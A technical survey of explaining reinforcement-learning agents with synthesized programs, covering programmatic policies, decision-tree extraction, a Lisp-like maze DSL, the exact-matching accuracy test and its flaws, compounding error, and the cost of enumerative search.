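# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents with Synthesized Programs: From Enumerative Search to Code Written by Language Models

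## Why explain a learned agent with a program

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and changes its behaviour to earn more. Agents trained this way have beaten champions at Go and learned to control robots. The result of training is usually a neural network, which is in effect a long list of numbers, and a person cannot tell from reading them why the agent took a particular action.

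One response to this problem is to explain the agent with a synthesized program. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, here a record of what the agent did. The search looks for a short program that makes the same choices as the agent in the same situations. People can then read the program in the hope of learning something about the agent.

### An agent in a maze

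Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning*, studied an agent that must find its way through a maze. At each step the agent sees a 5×5 patch of cells as a grid of integers, with different integers for walls, empty cells and the goal. It can move forward one cell, or turn left or right in place.

The state is the situation at one step. Strictly speaking the maze agent sees only part of its state, but work on programs mostly uses the word for whatever the agent observes, here the 25 cells. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

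$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}R_i\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward in the maze comes at the goal, discounting favours short routes. One observation together with the action the agent took there is a state-action pair. The sequence of such pairs from one run is a trajectory, and a consecutive piece of it is a sub-trajectory. A full run through this maze can take 100 steps.

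The policy is a neural network, and its size alone makes it hard to read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained one to drive a simulated racing car. It had three layers of 600 units each, along with some smaller layers. Two fully connected layers of that width have 360,000 weights between them. None of these weights is labelled or corresponds to "wall ahead" or "sharp bend", and the arithmetic that turns a state into an action is spread across the whole network.

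### Replacing the network or explaining it

Verma and colleagues wanted to get rid of the neural network used in deep reinforcement learning (DRL), and they describe their method as "replacing the DRL model with human readable source code". The network serves as a teacher during the search for a program, and the program then drives the car. This program, called a programmatic policy, is judged by the reward it earns, so it can brake where the network would have accelerated as long as the car still gets round the track.

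For Eberhardinger and colleagues the network stays in charge. They look for a post-hoc explanation, one that comes after training and leaves the agent alone. One of their programs, written in a small Lisp-like language, compares the contents of two cells in the patch. If the contents differ, the program's answer is "forward", and if they are the same, "left". That is enough to reproduce one recorded stretch of the agent's behaviour. Here any disagreement between program and network is an error in the explanation, however sensible the program's choice may be. (The two aims do blur: the group's long-term goal is a program that explains the decisions and also solves the maze.)

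Researchers give four reasons for preferring programs, most of which began as reasons to replace the learned agent with a program. Verma and colleagues argued that people can read a program, since a suitable language makes it compact and legible by construction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, argued mainly that engineers can check a program formally; they considered the same kind of proof for a network very slow where it was possible at all. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, add that software developers can edit a program to suit their own needs. Finally, a program may carry over to situations outside its training. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively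 Generalize*, make this point most clearly, arguing that a policy with a loop can repeat a manoeuvre more often than training required.

### Programmatic policies from 2018 to 2021

Verma and colleagues worked with TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The space of all possible programs is far too large to search blindly, so they supplied a sketch, a grammar that fixes the rough shape of the answer. Their sketch admitted only programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard device of control engineering that pushes a quantity toward a target according to the present error, the recent accumulated error and the rate at which the error changes. The search filled in the switching conditions and the constants. It aimed for a program $e$ at the smallest distance from the network $e_{\mathcal{N}}$,

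$$d(e_{\mathcal{N}},e)=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert e(h)-e_{\mathcal{N}}(h)\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of driving histories on which to compare the two. A half-good program steers the car into places where the network never goes, toward a wall for instance, and recordings of the network contain no advice for such places. The researchers therefore let the program drive, asked the network what it would have done in the situations that arose, and added the answers to $\mathcal{H}$. When they left out this step, or the sketch, twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race.

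Verma and colleagues' program for acceleration takes three lines and reads two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, on the simulator's scale, the program pushes the engine speed toward 0.44, and otherwise toward 0.40. The program is certainly readable, but the researchers concede that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they offer the listing itself as evidence. The program was slower than its teacher network, taking 61.6 seconds a lap against 54.3 on the easier training track and 2:39 against 1:50 on the harder one. But on four tracks not used in training, the program finished every time, while the network always crashed. The researchers also used standard tools to prove some properties of the program. For example, when the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, two successive acceleration commands differ by less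 than 0.49.

In the same year Bastani and colleagues made proof the purpose of the exercise. Their algorithm, VIPER, turns a network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. VIPER runs the current tree, collects the states it reaches, labels each with the network's action and fits a new tree to everything collected so far. It does not treat all states alike. It samples each state in proportion to

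$$V(s)-\min_{a}Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the network can expect from state $s$ onward and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. The difference is the cost of the worst possible mistake in $s$, so the tree spends its branches where mistakes are expensive. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967.

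The group verified less than the word "verifiable" may suggest. They had no model of the real Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They proved only that small disturbances of the state leave its action unchanged at five randomly chosen states. For a toy version, in which a ball bounces between walls above a single paddle, they tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses, but the solver found that it can lose if the ball starts close to one side, because the paddle jitters back and forth and sometimes lets the ball through. They added one node at the top of the tree, and the solver then took under five seconds to prove that the new tree never loses. For cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. They also proved stability near the upright position,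 but for a tree whose teacher was a classical controller instead of a network.

These trees also become harder to read as they grow. The tree for cart-pole needs only three nodes, which anybody can read, but the one for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757. Size remains a problem in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which capped the depth of its scheduling programs at four because people struggle with large ones, but still gave an example program to ChatGPT-4.1 to interpret.

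Most early programmatic policies were stateless, as the review of earlier work in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) notes. A stateless policy has no memory, so it cannot count how many times it has done something. Inala and colleagues instead used state machines, which have a few modes, each with its own simple action, and switch between them when the observation meets certain conditions. In their example, a car boxed in between two parked cars drives forward and to the left until it is close to the car in front, then backs up to the right until it is close to the car behind. Each movement is a mode, and the car alternates between the two until it has room to leave. A tighter gap needs more repetitions but no new rules. None of their tasks took more than four modes, and they warn that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of modes. The teacher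 was an optimizer that worked out action sequences from a model of the car, so there was no network to explain.

LEAPS, the system that Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, learns from reward alone, without a teacher. It first trains on 50,000 random programs for Karel, a robot in a grid world, and learns to encode each program as a vector so that programs with similar behaviour lie close together. Given a task, it samples vectors, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and then samples closer to the vectors whose programs earned the most reward. The programs can contain loops and nested conditions. In both tasks of the main comparison, programs found on 8×8 and 12×12 grids kept a perfect score on 100×100 grids, while the neural policies' scores fell to nearly zero. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues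 (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, report that this family of methods needs tens of millions of program runs.

Trivedi and colleagues also had people with a basic grasp of programming edit imperfect LEAPS programs. On average, three edits raised the reward by 97.1% and five raised it by 125%. The acknowledgements thank three people for taking part, so the result shows that editing can work but is weak evidence of how often it would.

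### Do programs really carry over better?

Of these claims, the one that programs handle new situations better than networks has held up least well in later work. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited the racing, Karel and parking experiments to check whether the comparison had been fair to the networks. They suspected that the racing program could complete new tracks because it drove slowly, so they halved the reward's weight on forward speed and trained new networks. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track, and of those, 76% also finished one unseen track and 69% the other. Only 4 of 15 learned to complete the harder training track, but all four also finished both unseen tracks. In Karel, they gave a simple network the same few perceptions that the programs have,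 plus its own last action, and it scored perfectly on 100×100 grids in four of five tasks.

The parking results were less clear. Two of 30 state machines could leave all 100 of the tighter test spaces, and none of the 15 networks could, yet the average success rate was 16% for the machines and 18% for the networks. Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that the old benchmarks were the wrong tests of whether programs generalize better. They built a sparse maze that requires remembering visited cells. In this maze, a search driven by a language model produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on a map of any size, while a recurrent network failed even on the small maps. The program does assume that the agent can jump between distant cells. Programs may well generalize better on tasks that need a real algorithm, but on the tasks that made the argument famous, much of their advantage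 came from the inputs the networks received and the behavior their reward encouraged.

### When the network stays in charge

All of this early work replaces a network or does without one, so its successes are not necessarily evidence that programs make good explanations, and some are evidence against it. The racing program finished four tracks on which the network crashed, so a reader who used the program to predict the network's behaviour would have been wrong on all four. The two also drove differently on the easier training track, where the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network.

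Proofs have the same limit. The flaw that the solver found in toy Pong was in the tree, not the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has flaws of its own. A theorem about the tree holds for the network only in states where the two agree. Showing that they agree everywhere would require analysing the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. Editing the program also leaves the network unchanged. The remaining benefit for explanation is that people can read the program, but this is useful only if the program describes the agent accurately.

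There are other ways to explain an agent. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influenced a choice, such as a few cells in the maze patch, but it does not give the rule that connects those cells to the action. Selected demonstrations show what the agent does at certain moments, but the viewer has to guess the rule. Written summaries describe the policy in ordinary sentences, which are easy to understand but can't be executed. A program gives both the condition and the action, and anyone can run it on the recorded states and count how often its action differs from the agent's. Eberhardinger and colleagues also draw something like a saliency map from their programs by colouring the cells that a program looks up, although the network may have relied on other cells.

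A synthesized program's value as an explanation therefore depends on how much of the agent's behaviour it covers and whether it is faithful. A run through the maze can last 100 steps, but the programs of 2023 matched stretches of about 30 at most. A program that matches the agent's actions is faithful only if it also depends on the same features of the state as the agent's choices do.

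## The language of the programs and the test they must pass

Searching for a program that explains an agent requires first choosing a language to write it in and a test it must pass. The language limits what an explanation can include, and the test determines which programs count as explanations.

### A small language for grids

In their 2023 study of grid environments, Eberhardinger and colleagues used a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. It takes its form from Lisp, in which every operation is a bracketed list with the function first and its inputs after it, so that "2 plus 3" becomes `(+ 2 3)`. The building blocks, or primitives, are either plain values or functions. These are the ones for the maze:

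| Primitive | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `left`, `right`, `forward` | none | action |
| `0` to `5` | none | integer |
| `wall`, `empty`, `goal` | none | object |
| `direction-0` to `direction-3` | none | direction |
| `get` | map, integer, integer | cell |
| `get-game-obj` | cell | object |
| `eq-obj?` | cell, object | true or false |
| `eq-direction?` | direction, direction | true or false |
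| `and`, `or` | two truth values | true or false |
| `not` | one truth value | true or false |
| `if` | truth value, two alternatives | one of the alternatives |

The map is the grid of integers that the agent observes. A maze program also receives the direction in which the agent is facing. Here is a complete program:

```
(lambda (x y)
  (if (eq-obj? (get x 2 1) wall)
      left
      forward))
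```

The word `lambda` introduces the inputs, with `x` for the map and `y` for the direction. `get` fetches the cell at position (2, 1), `eq-obj?` checks whether it contains a wall, and `if` picks an action based on the result. The agent turns left if there is a wall at (2, 1) and goes forward otherwise. That cell is directly in front of the agent, so this is a simple rule for walking down a corridor. The program does not use `y`.

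Every primitive has a type, which specifies its inputs and output. `if` needs a truth value as its first input, so `(if left 3 wall)` is not a valid program and the search never builds it. Types also exclude some programs that would run but make no sense. For example, `eq-obj?` must have a cell as one of its inputs, so no program can test whether a wall is a wall. The 2023 language still allowed programs to compare two fixed directions. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) required one of the two to be the agent's own direction, which made programs shorter. Types still allow some meaningless conditions, such as one that requires a cell to be both a wall and empty, which is never true.

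The researchers turned the language into a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building programs in which each rule has a probability, and they gave every primitive the same probability. Suppose, to keep the count simple, that `if` can return only actions. An action is then `left`, `right`, `forward` or an `if`, with a chance of 1/4 each. A truth value can come from five functions, a coordinate from six integers, and an object from the three constants or `get-game-obj`. The chance of generating the corridor program is the product of the choices that go into it (`if`, `eq-obj?`, the two coordinates, `wall`, `left` and `forward`):

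$$\frac14\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac16\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac14=\frac{1}{46{,}080}.$$

The program that consists only of `left` has a probability of 1/4. Equal probabilities for primitives therefore heavily favour short programs, and the number of possible programs grows very fast with length.

The language has no loops, arithmetic or memory, so its programs are stateless and can scan a row for an enemy only by naming each cell individually.

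### Three environments and their recordings

The experiments use a medium-sized "perfect" maze, which has a single route between any two points. The agent earns a reward only when it finds the exit. The environment always aligns the 5×5 view to the agent, so "the cell in front" has the same coordinates at every step. Without this alignment, the corridor program would need a separate case for each direction.

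The other two environments come from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games on 10×10 grids. In Asterix the board holds gold and enemies, and in Space Invaders the agent controls a cannon among enemies and bullets. MinAtar supplies a separate layer for each kind of object, and the researchers merged the layers into a single grid of integers. The actions include "fire" and "do nothing". The full language has functions for comparing the coordinates of two objects. These games are harder to describe in the DSL, where a condition such as "there is an enemy somewhere in the top row" can take ten comparisons joined by `or`.

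In each environment, the researchers trained an agent with standard settings and recorded its state-action pairs as it played. Complete runs can last up to 1,000 steps, depending on the environment, so the researchers cut the recordings into sub-trajectories "to be able to find programs at all". These sub-trajectories start at three steps and get longer as the search succeeds.

### The matching test

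For a program $\rho$ and a sub-trajectory $\tau$, let $\mathrm{EXEC}(\rho,s)$ be the action that the program returns in state $s$. The test is

$$g(\rho,\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{EXEC}(\rho,s)=a \text{ for every } (s,a)\in\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One wrong action anywhere in the sub-trajectory brings the score to zero. The search usually returns many programs. For the whole set $P$ of them, $f(P,\tau)$ is 1 if at least one program in $P$ passes on $\tau$, and 0 if none does. The matching accuracy is the average of $f$ over the $N$ sub-trajectories in the data set $D$:

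$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{\tau\in D}f(P,\tau).$$

Suppose there are three sub-trajectories of three steps each. In the first, the agent walks down a straight corridor. In the second, it walks up to a wall, turns left and walks on. The third is the same as the second, except that the agent turns right. Suppose also that the search has found the corridor program above and its mirror image, which turns right at a wall.

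| Sub-trajectory | Agent's actions | $g$, turns left at walls | $g$, turns right at walls | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | forward, forward, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left bend | forward, left, forward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right bend | forward, right, forward | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy is 3/3, or 100%, even though each program fails on one of the three pieces and the two contradict each other at every wall. High accuracy means only that each piece of behaviour has some program that fits it, not that one program describes the agent. In this example, a single program could describe the agent by turning right at a wall if there is also a wall on the left, and otherwise turning left, but finding it would not raise the accuracy.

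The test is also harsh because it gives the program that turns left no credit for its two correct actions at the right bend, even though the program gets eight of the nine actions right.

For the final evaluation, Eberhardinger and colleagues took sub-trajectories from new runs of the same agent and ran the search on them before computing the score. The accuracy therefore measures how often the search can find a program that fits a sub-trajectory it has been given, not how often a program found on one sub-trajectory predicts the next. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching is a limited metric, since an agent can often reach a goal in many different ways, and they describe it as a stand-in until a program can cover the whole policy.

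### A lookup table passes

A program can pass the test by listing every state in the recording with its recorded action, provided the same state always goes with the same action. Such a program is easy to write in the DSL. Identifying one view of the maze exactly takes 25 comparisons, so a sub-trajectory of 30 steps needs at most 750 comparisons in a long chain of `if`s. But the program explains nothing, because it only repeats the recording in another notation, and its answer for any state outside the recording is arbitrary.

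Neither $g$ nor $f$ excludes this program. In practice, the search keeps it out by trying short programs long before it would reach one with 750 comparisons. The explanatory value of a match therefore comes largely from the program being short, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two methods with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they explain if one needs programs ten times as long.

Length is also a matter of degree. The huge half-cheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted lies between a rule and a table. Even a very short program can work like a small table when the recording is short. If the agent turns left once in five steps, a program can separate "left" from "forward" by checking any cell that happens to look different at that step. The program may therefore give a false explanation, because the agent may not have relied on that cell.

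Even the table fails on some recordings. If the agent has a memory or chooses partly at random, it may act differently in two states that look identical, and no program that reads only the current observation can match both actions.

### Letting the program act

The matching test runs the program on states that the agent reached. In a closed-loop test, the program itself controls the environment, so its actions determine which states it receives next.

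The corridor program shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. It matches every recorded piece that contains only straight stretches and left bends. But when it controls an agent in a corridor with a left bend followed by a right bend, the agent turns left at the right bend, faces the side wall, turns left again and walks back. In this direction the left bend is a right bend, so the agent turns around there too and walks back and forth between the two bends forever. On the way back it also enters states that the recording may not contain, since an agent that has learned the route does not need to walk down the corridor in the other direction.

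Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from examples, call this compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound its size in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Over $T$ recorded steps, it makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. When it acts for itself, the average can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, because a mistake at any step can lead to states the expert never visits, where the learner may be wrong at every remaining step. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is 0.1 mistakes on the recorded steps and up to 10 when the learner acts for itself. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the upper bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

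This is a worst case. In a deterministic environment, a program that matches a complete run will retrace it exactly if it starts from the same state. The program can diverge from the agent if it starts from a different state, if events are random, or if it continues past the end of the part it matched. The 2023 programs match only parts of runs.

More recordings of the same kind help little. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to play *Super Mario Bros.* by copying a near-optimal planner. The controller kept getting stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its recordings never showed what to do when standing right next to an obstacle. In a kart-racing game, training on more laps by a human expert brought no improvement because the laps were nearly all alike.

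Their remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, and the learner adds them to its training data. After 15 rounds of this in the kart game, where the track floats in space, the controller never fell off. Both VIPER and the racing-program search of Verma and colleagues are modeled on DAgger, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard way of reducing compounding errors. It suits the explanation of a trained agent particularly well because the expert is a network that anyone can query at any time with almost no effort.

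How much the queries help depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. In the maze, turning the wrong way on the spot adds only a couple of steps, so $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a similar result for recoverable tasks. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without any such assumption, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case,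 even if it can query the expert.

The number of mistakes can also be misleading. Bastani and colleagues constructed a row of states in which the best policy is to walk left and step down through an exit just before the end. With a time limit of 30 steps, that exit is worth 30 points, and the far right end of the row is worth slightly more than 29. The policy "always left" differs from the best policy only at the exit, but it earns nothing because it walks past. "Always right" earns more than 29 points, even though it differs from the best policy almost everywhere. The best run is eight steps left and one step down. If that run is cut into three pieces of three steps, "always left" passes the matching test on two of them, although it misses the exit, the only decision that matters.

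Most closed-loop tests in this literature measure reward, which suits researchers who want to replace the network. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tree programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. They also performed comparably on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d and Hopper. One plausible reason is that Walker2d and Hopper can fall over, which is a mistake with a large $u$. But as the racing program showed, high reward does not prove that a program explains the network well. A test of an explanation should let the program act, query the network in every state the program reaches and count the disagreements. Eberhardinger and colleagues had the trained agents needed for this test but report accuracy only on recorded states.

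### What built-in knowledge buys

The maze language offers little beyond cells and comparisons. A year earlier, the same group had built much more into the language used in *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2022). That paper uses a grid game in which several agents collect fruit. Each agent and each fruit has a level, and agents have to cooperate to pick up a fruit whose level is too high for one of them alone. The grammar included ready-made conditions for whether there is fruit to the north, south, east or west and whether the agent can pick it up. The method generates small yes-or-no tests from the grammar, joins them into logical formulas using decision trees, and lets 25 formulas vote on each action. The training data also provided guidance, since the researchers labelled as wrong only those actions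 that took the agent further from the fruit.

With this help, 50 demonstrations were enough, and 15 did almost as well. The demonstrations came from a network trained on a 5×5 grid with two players. On that grid the programs earned an average reward of 0.82 and the network 0.98. The programs outperformed the network on larger grids, earning 0.71 against 0.27 on an 8×8 grid and 0.56 against 0.03 on an 18×18 grid.

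These figures overstate the programs' advantage. The network accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so on the larger grids the researchers restricted it to a 5×5 view, while a condition such as "there is fruit to the east" has no stated limit on distance. When no fruit is in view, the network has little information to act on. Rajabpour and colleagues later found that the same kind of mismatch in inputs was behind the programs' advantage in Karel. The study shows that a good vocabulary carries over to larger grids, which is a real benefit, but most of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the vocabulary.

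The programs can do only what their vocabulary can express, and this vocabulary had no adequate way to express a route around another agent. When all agents ran the same program, rewards fell on every grid, probably because the agents blocked one another. The group concluded that programs in this game are readable and general only with "a strong prior in the DSL". They suggested that a system might instead learn the functions it needs, but this would require many more demonstrations and much more computing.

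Built-in concepts carry a further risk when programs serve as explanations, because a reader could easily mistake the researchers' assumptions for discoveries about the agent. If "fruit to the east" is a primitive, it will appear in the programs whether or not the network represents anything of the kind. The sparse maze language reduces this risk, but using it still means assuming that the agent's choices depend on whole cells and named objects.

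### Continuous numbers and images

Grids suit this approach because everything in them is discrete, so a program can check whether two cells hold the same object. Two readings of a speed sensor are almost never equal, so `eq-obj?` has no useful counterpart, and a program needs thresholds such as "speed above 0.44" instead. The search then has to find real numbers as well as a structure. Verma and colleagues did this in two steps, listing program templates with blanks for the numbers and then tuning the numbers with an optimizer. The matching test also fails when the actions are continuous. A program that steers at 0.30 where the network steers at 0.31 has $g=0$, even though it describes the network well, so Verma and colleagues measured the distance between the actions.

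Images are harder still because no single pixel corresponds to a wall or a ball, so `get` would return something that means nothing to a reader. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest first running an object detector, a separate model that turns the picture into a list of objects for the program to use. They have not tried this, and any detector error would end up in the explanation. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree has a subtler problem. It reads seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, but the network it copies plays from the images. The tree can match the network's moves perfectly and still describe them in terms of quantities that the network never received as inputs.

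## Searching by enumeration, and why long behaviour defeats it

The most direct way to find a program that passes the matching test is to try the programs of the language one by one. Eberhardinger and colleagues used this method, called enumerative search, as the baseline in their 2023 experiments, where it matched at most a few dozen steps of behaviour.

### How the search works

The search builds programs from the outside in. It starts with an empty slot that must hold an action and fills it in every way the grammar allows: `left`, `right`, `forward`, or an `if` with three empty slots of its own, which it fills in turn. The probability of an unfinished program is the product of the probabilities of the choices made so far, so further choices cannot raise it. The search can therefore set an unlikely fragment aside until it has processed everything more probable, and it produces finished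 programs in order from most to least probable.

The search runs each finished program on the recorded states in order and discards it at the first wrong action. In their 2023 experiments, Eberhardinger and colleagues stopped the search once it had found the five most probable matching programs or had run for 720 seconds.

A program's probability also limits how long the search can take to reach it. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so no more than $1/p$ programs can have a probability of $p$ or higher. The corridor program, which turns left at a wall and otherwise goes forward, had a probability of 1/46,080 in the simplified grammar above, so it must be among the first 46,080 programs. A computer can test that many in seconds.

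Enumeration has one advantage for explanation. It tries probable programs first, and these are mostly short, so the first match is about as short as a match can be and the search is unlikely to have missed a much simpler rule. But the order is fixed in advance, so when a program gets 29 of 30 actions right, the search does not go on to try similar programs. As Eberhardinger and colleagues pointed out a year later, it also starts from scratch for each sub-trajectory length, even though the longer sub-trajectories resemble the shorter ones.

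### Guidance from a neural network

Neural guidance keeps this procedure but takes the probabilities from a neural network. In *DreamCoder* (2020), by Ellis, Wong and colleagues, the network predicts from the task which primitives its solution is likely to contain. The search still lists programs in decreasing order of probability, so if the network has learned that programs for the maze usually check the cell in front of the agent, those programs come earlier in the list.

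Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose the network gives `if` a probability of 1/2 and `left` and `forward` 1/4 each. Suppose it also gives 1/2 to `eq-obj?`, to `wall` and to each of the two coordinates. The corridor program then has a probability of

$$\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac14=\frac{1}{512},$$

so the search finds it within 512 programs instead of 46,080. The saving grows with the program. With equal probabilities, each further `if` that tests a cell multiplies the limit by 11,520, and with the network's probabilities by only 128. But 128 is optimistic, because a second test is useful only if it looks at something new. A network that has to allow for several different cells must spread its probability over all of them.

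Ellis and colleagues alternate between running the search and training the network. Half of the training examples are tasks that the search has already solved. For the other half, the system generates a random program, runs it, and treats the result as a new task. It then looks for the most probable program that solves this task and trains the network to predict that program instead of the original one. Since many equivalent programs usually produce the same behaviour, this teaches the network to predict one of them rather than spread its guesses over all of them.

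The network can be small. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) applied DreamCoder to patterns on 4×4 boards, where a program steers a pen that marks squares. The network had one layer that scans the board for local patterns, two layers of 64 units, and an output layer. For the maze, Eberhardinger and colleagues based the part of their network that reads the grid on the trained agent's own network, and trained on 5,000 programs.

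On its original tasks DreamCoder was very successful. Ellis and colleagues tested it on 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The network deserves only part of the credit, because DreamCoder also adds recurring fragments of its programs to the language as new functions. Ellis and colleagues describe the division of labour with a rough formula for the difficulty of the search:

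$$\text{difficulty}\approx\text{breadth}^{\,\text{depth}}.$$

The breadth of the search is the number of likely options at each choice, and its depth is the size of the program. The network reduces the breadth, and the new functions reduce the depth by making programs shorter. With the network's guidance alone, the difficulty still grows exponentially with program size.

### A thousand times more programs for each decision

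A cut-down version of the maze language makes it possible to count the programs exactly. The count is an illustration, not a published figure. In this version a program can consist only of actions and `if`s, and every `if` makes a single test. The test may ask whether a certain cell contains a certain object, which gives 6×6 pairs of coordinates times 3 objects, or 108 tests. Or it may ask whether the agent is facing one of the 4 directions. That makes 112 tests, and there are 3 actions. (The agent's view has only 25 cells, but the integers of the language run from 0 to 5.)

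A program with $n$ `if`s has $n$ tests to choose. It also has $n+1$ places for an action, since every `if` puts two branches where there was one. The `if`s can be nested in different ways: with two of them, the inner one can sit in either branch of the outer one. The number of such arrangements is the Catalan number $C_n$, which is 1, 2, 5 and 14 for $n$ from 1 to 4. The number of programs is therefore

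$$N(n)=C_n\cdot 112^{\,n}\cdot 3^{\,n+1},\qquad C_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}.$$

Ellis and colleagues ran plain enumeration for 24 hours on each of their tasks, testing up to 400 million programs per task. Their language and hardware were different, so these figures are only a rough guide to the time involved.

| Number of `if`s | Programs | Time at 400 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | 0.2 seconds |
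| 2 | 677,376 | 2.4 minutes |
| 3 | about 5.7 × 10⁸ | 34 hours |
| 4 | about 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 years |
| 5 | about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3,700 years |

At this speed, the search can cover every program with up to two `if`s in 720 seconds, plus about half a percent of those with three. In an hour, it would cover less than 3% of the programs with three. This may be why Eberhardinger and colleagues found no improvement from the longer time limits they tried.

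*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, credits early neural guidance with making search about ten times faster. Each further `if` multiplies the search effort by nearly a thousand, so on a logarithmic scale a tenfold speedup offsets about a third of the increase from one more `if`.

Many of the programs in the table are redundant. A third of those with one `if` have the same action in both branches, so they do the same as a program without the `if`. A search can skip these duplicates, and limiting the coordinates to the 25 real cells would cut the number of programs with four `if`s to a quarter. Even with both changes, the number of programs would follow the same pattern of growth. The real maze language is much larger than this one, because it lets programs combine tests with `and`, `or` and `not` and use a further `if` to compute a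 coordinate or an object.

### What the length of the behaviour has to do with it

This count does not depend on the number of recorded steps. The length of the recording directly affects only the time needed to check candidates, which grows at most in proportion to the length and usually far less. For example, a wrong program that picks among three actions at random fails after 1.5 states on average, whether the recording has ten steps or a thousand. *Narcissus* (2026), a system for enumerative synthesis, also starts from the premise that checking a candidate takes much less computation than finding one that passes.

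Long behaviour is hard to match because it usually contains more distinct decisions. If the agent walks straight down a corridor for 20 steps, the program `forward` matches all of them, and it is one of the first programs in the list. If the agent goes forward, turns left, goes forward and turns right, the program needs two `if`s to choose among three different actions, even though it covers only four steps.

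Short pieces are also easier to match by coincidence. Suppose the agent turns once in five steps, and each of the 25 cells in view is independently equally likely to be a wall or empty at each step. On average, 1.6 cells will have one value at the turn and the other value at all four other steps, so a test of any one of them would predict the turn. In a piece of 20 steps with one turn, the average drops to about 0.00005. Real views overlap from step to step, so the true figures are different, but longer recordings still rule out most accidental matches. The search then has to find a program closer to the rule the agent follows, which may need more tests.

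If the agent's behaviour had no pattern, short programs could not reliably match long stretches of it. Over 13 steps there are $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, possible sequences of actions. Only 678,387 programs in the cut-down language have two `if`s or fewer, so they must miss more than half of these sequences. Allowing a third `if` multiplies the work by almost a thousand, but raises the length at which some sequences must go unmatched only from 13 steps to 19. The 2023 searches got well beyond this because the agent's behaviour is regular, which is a reason to take a short program that matches 40 steps more seriously than one that matches five.

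### Choices that depend on the past

More computing time can't help if no program in the language matches the behaviour. That can happen when an agent has a memory, since the maze programs read only the agent's current view and direction.

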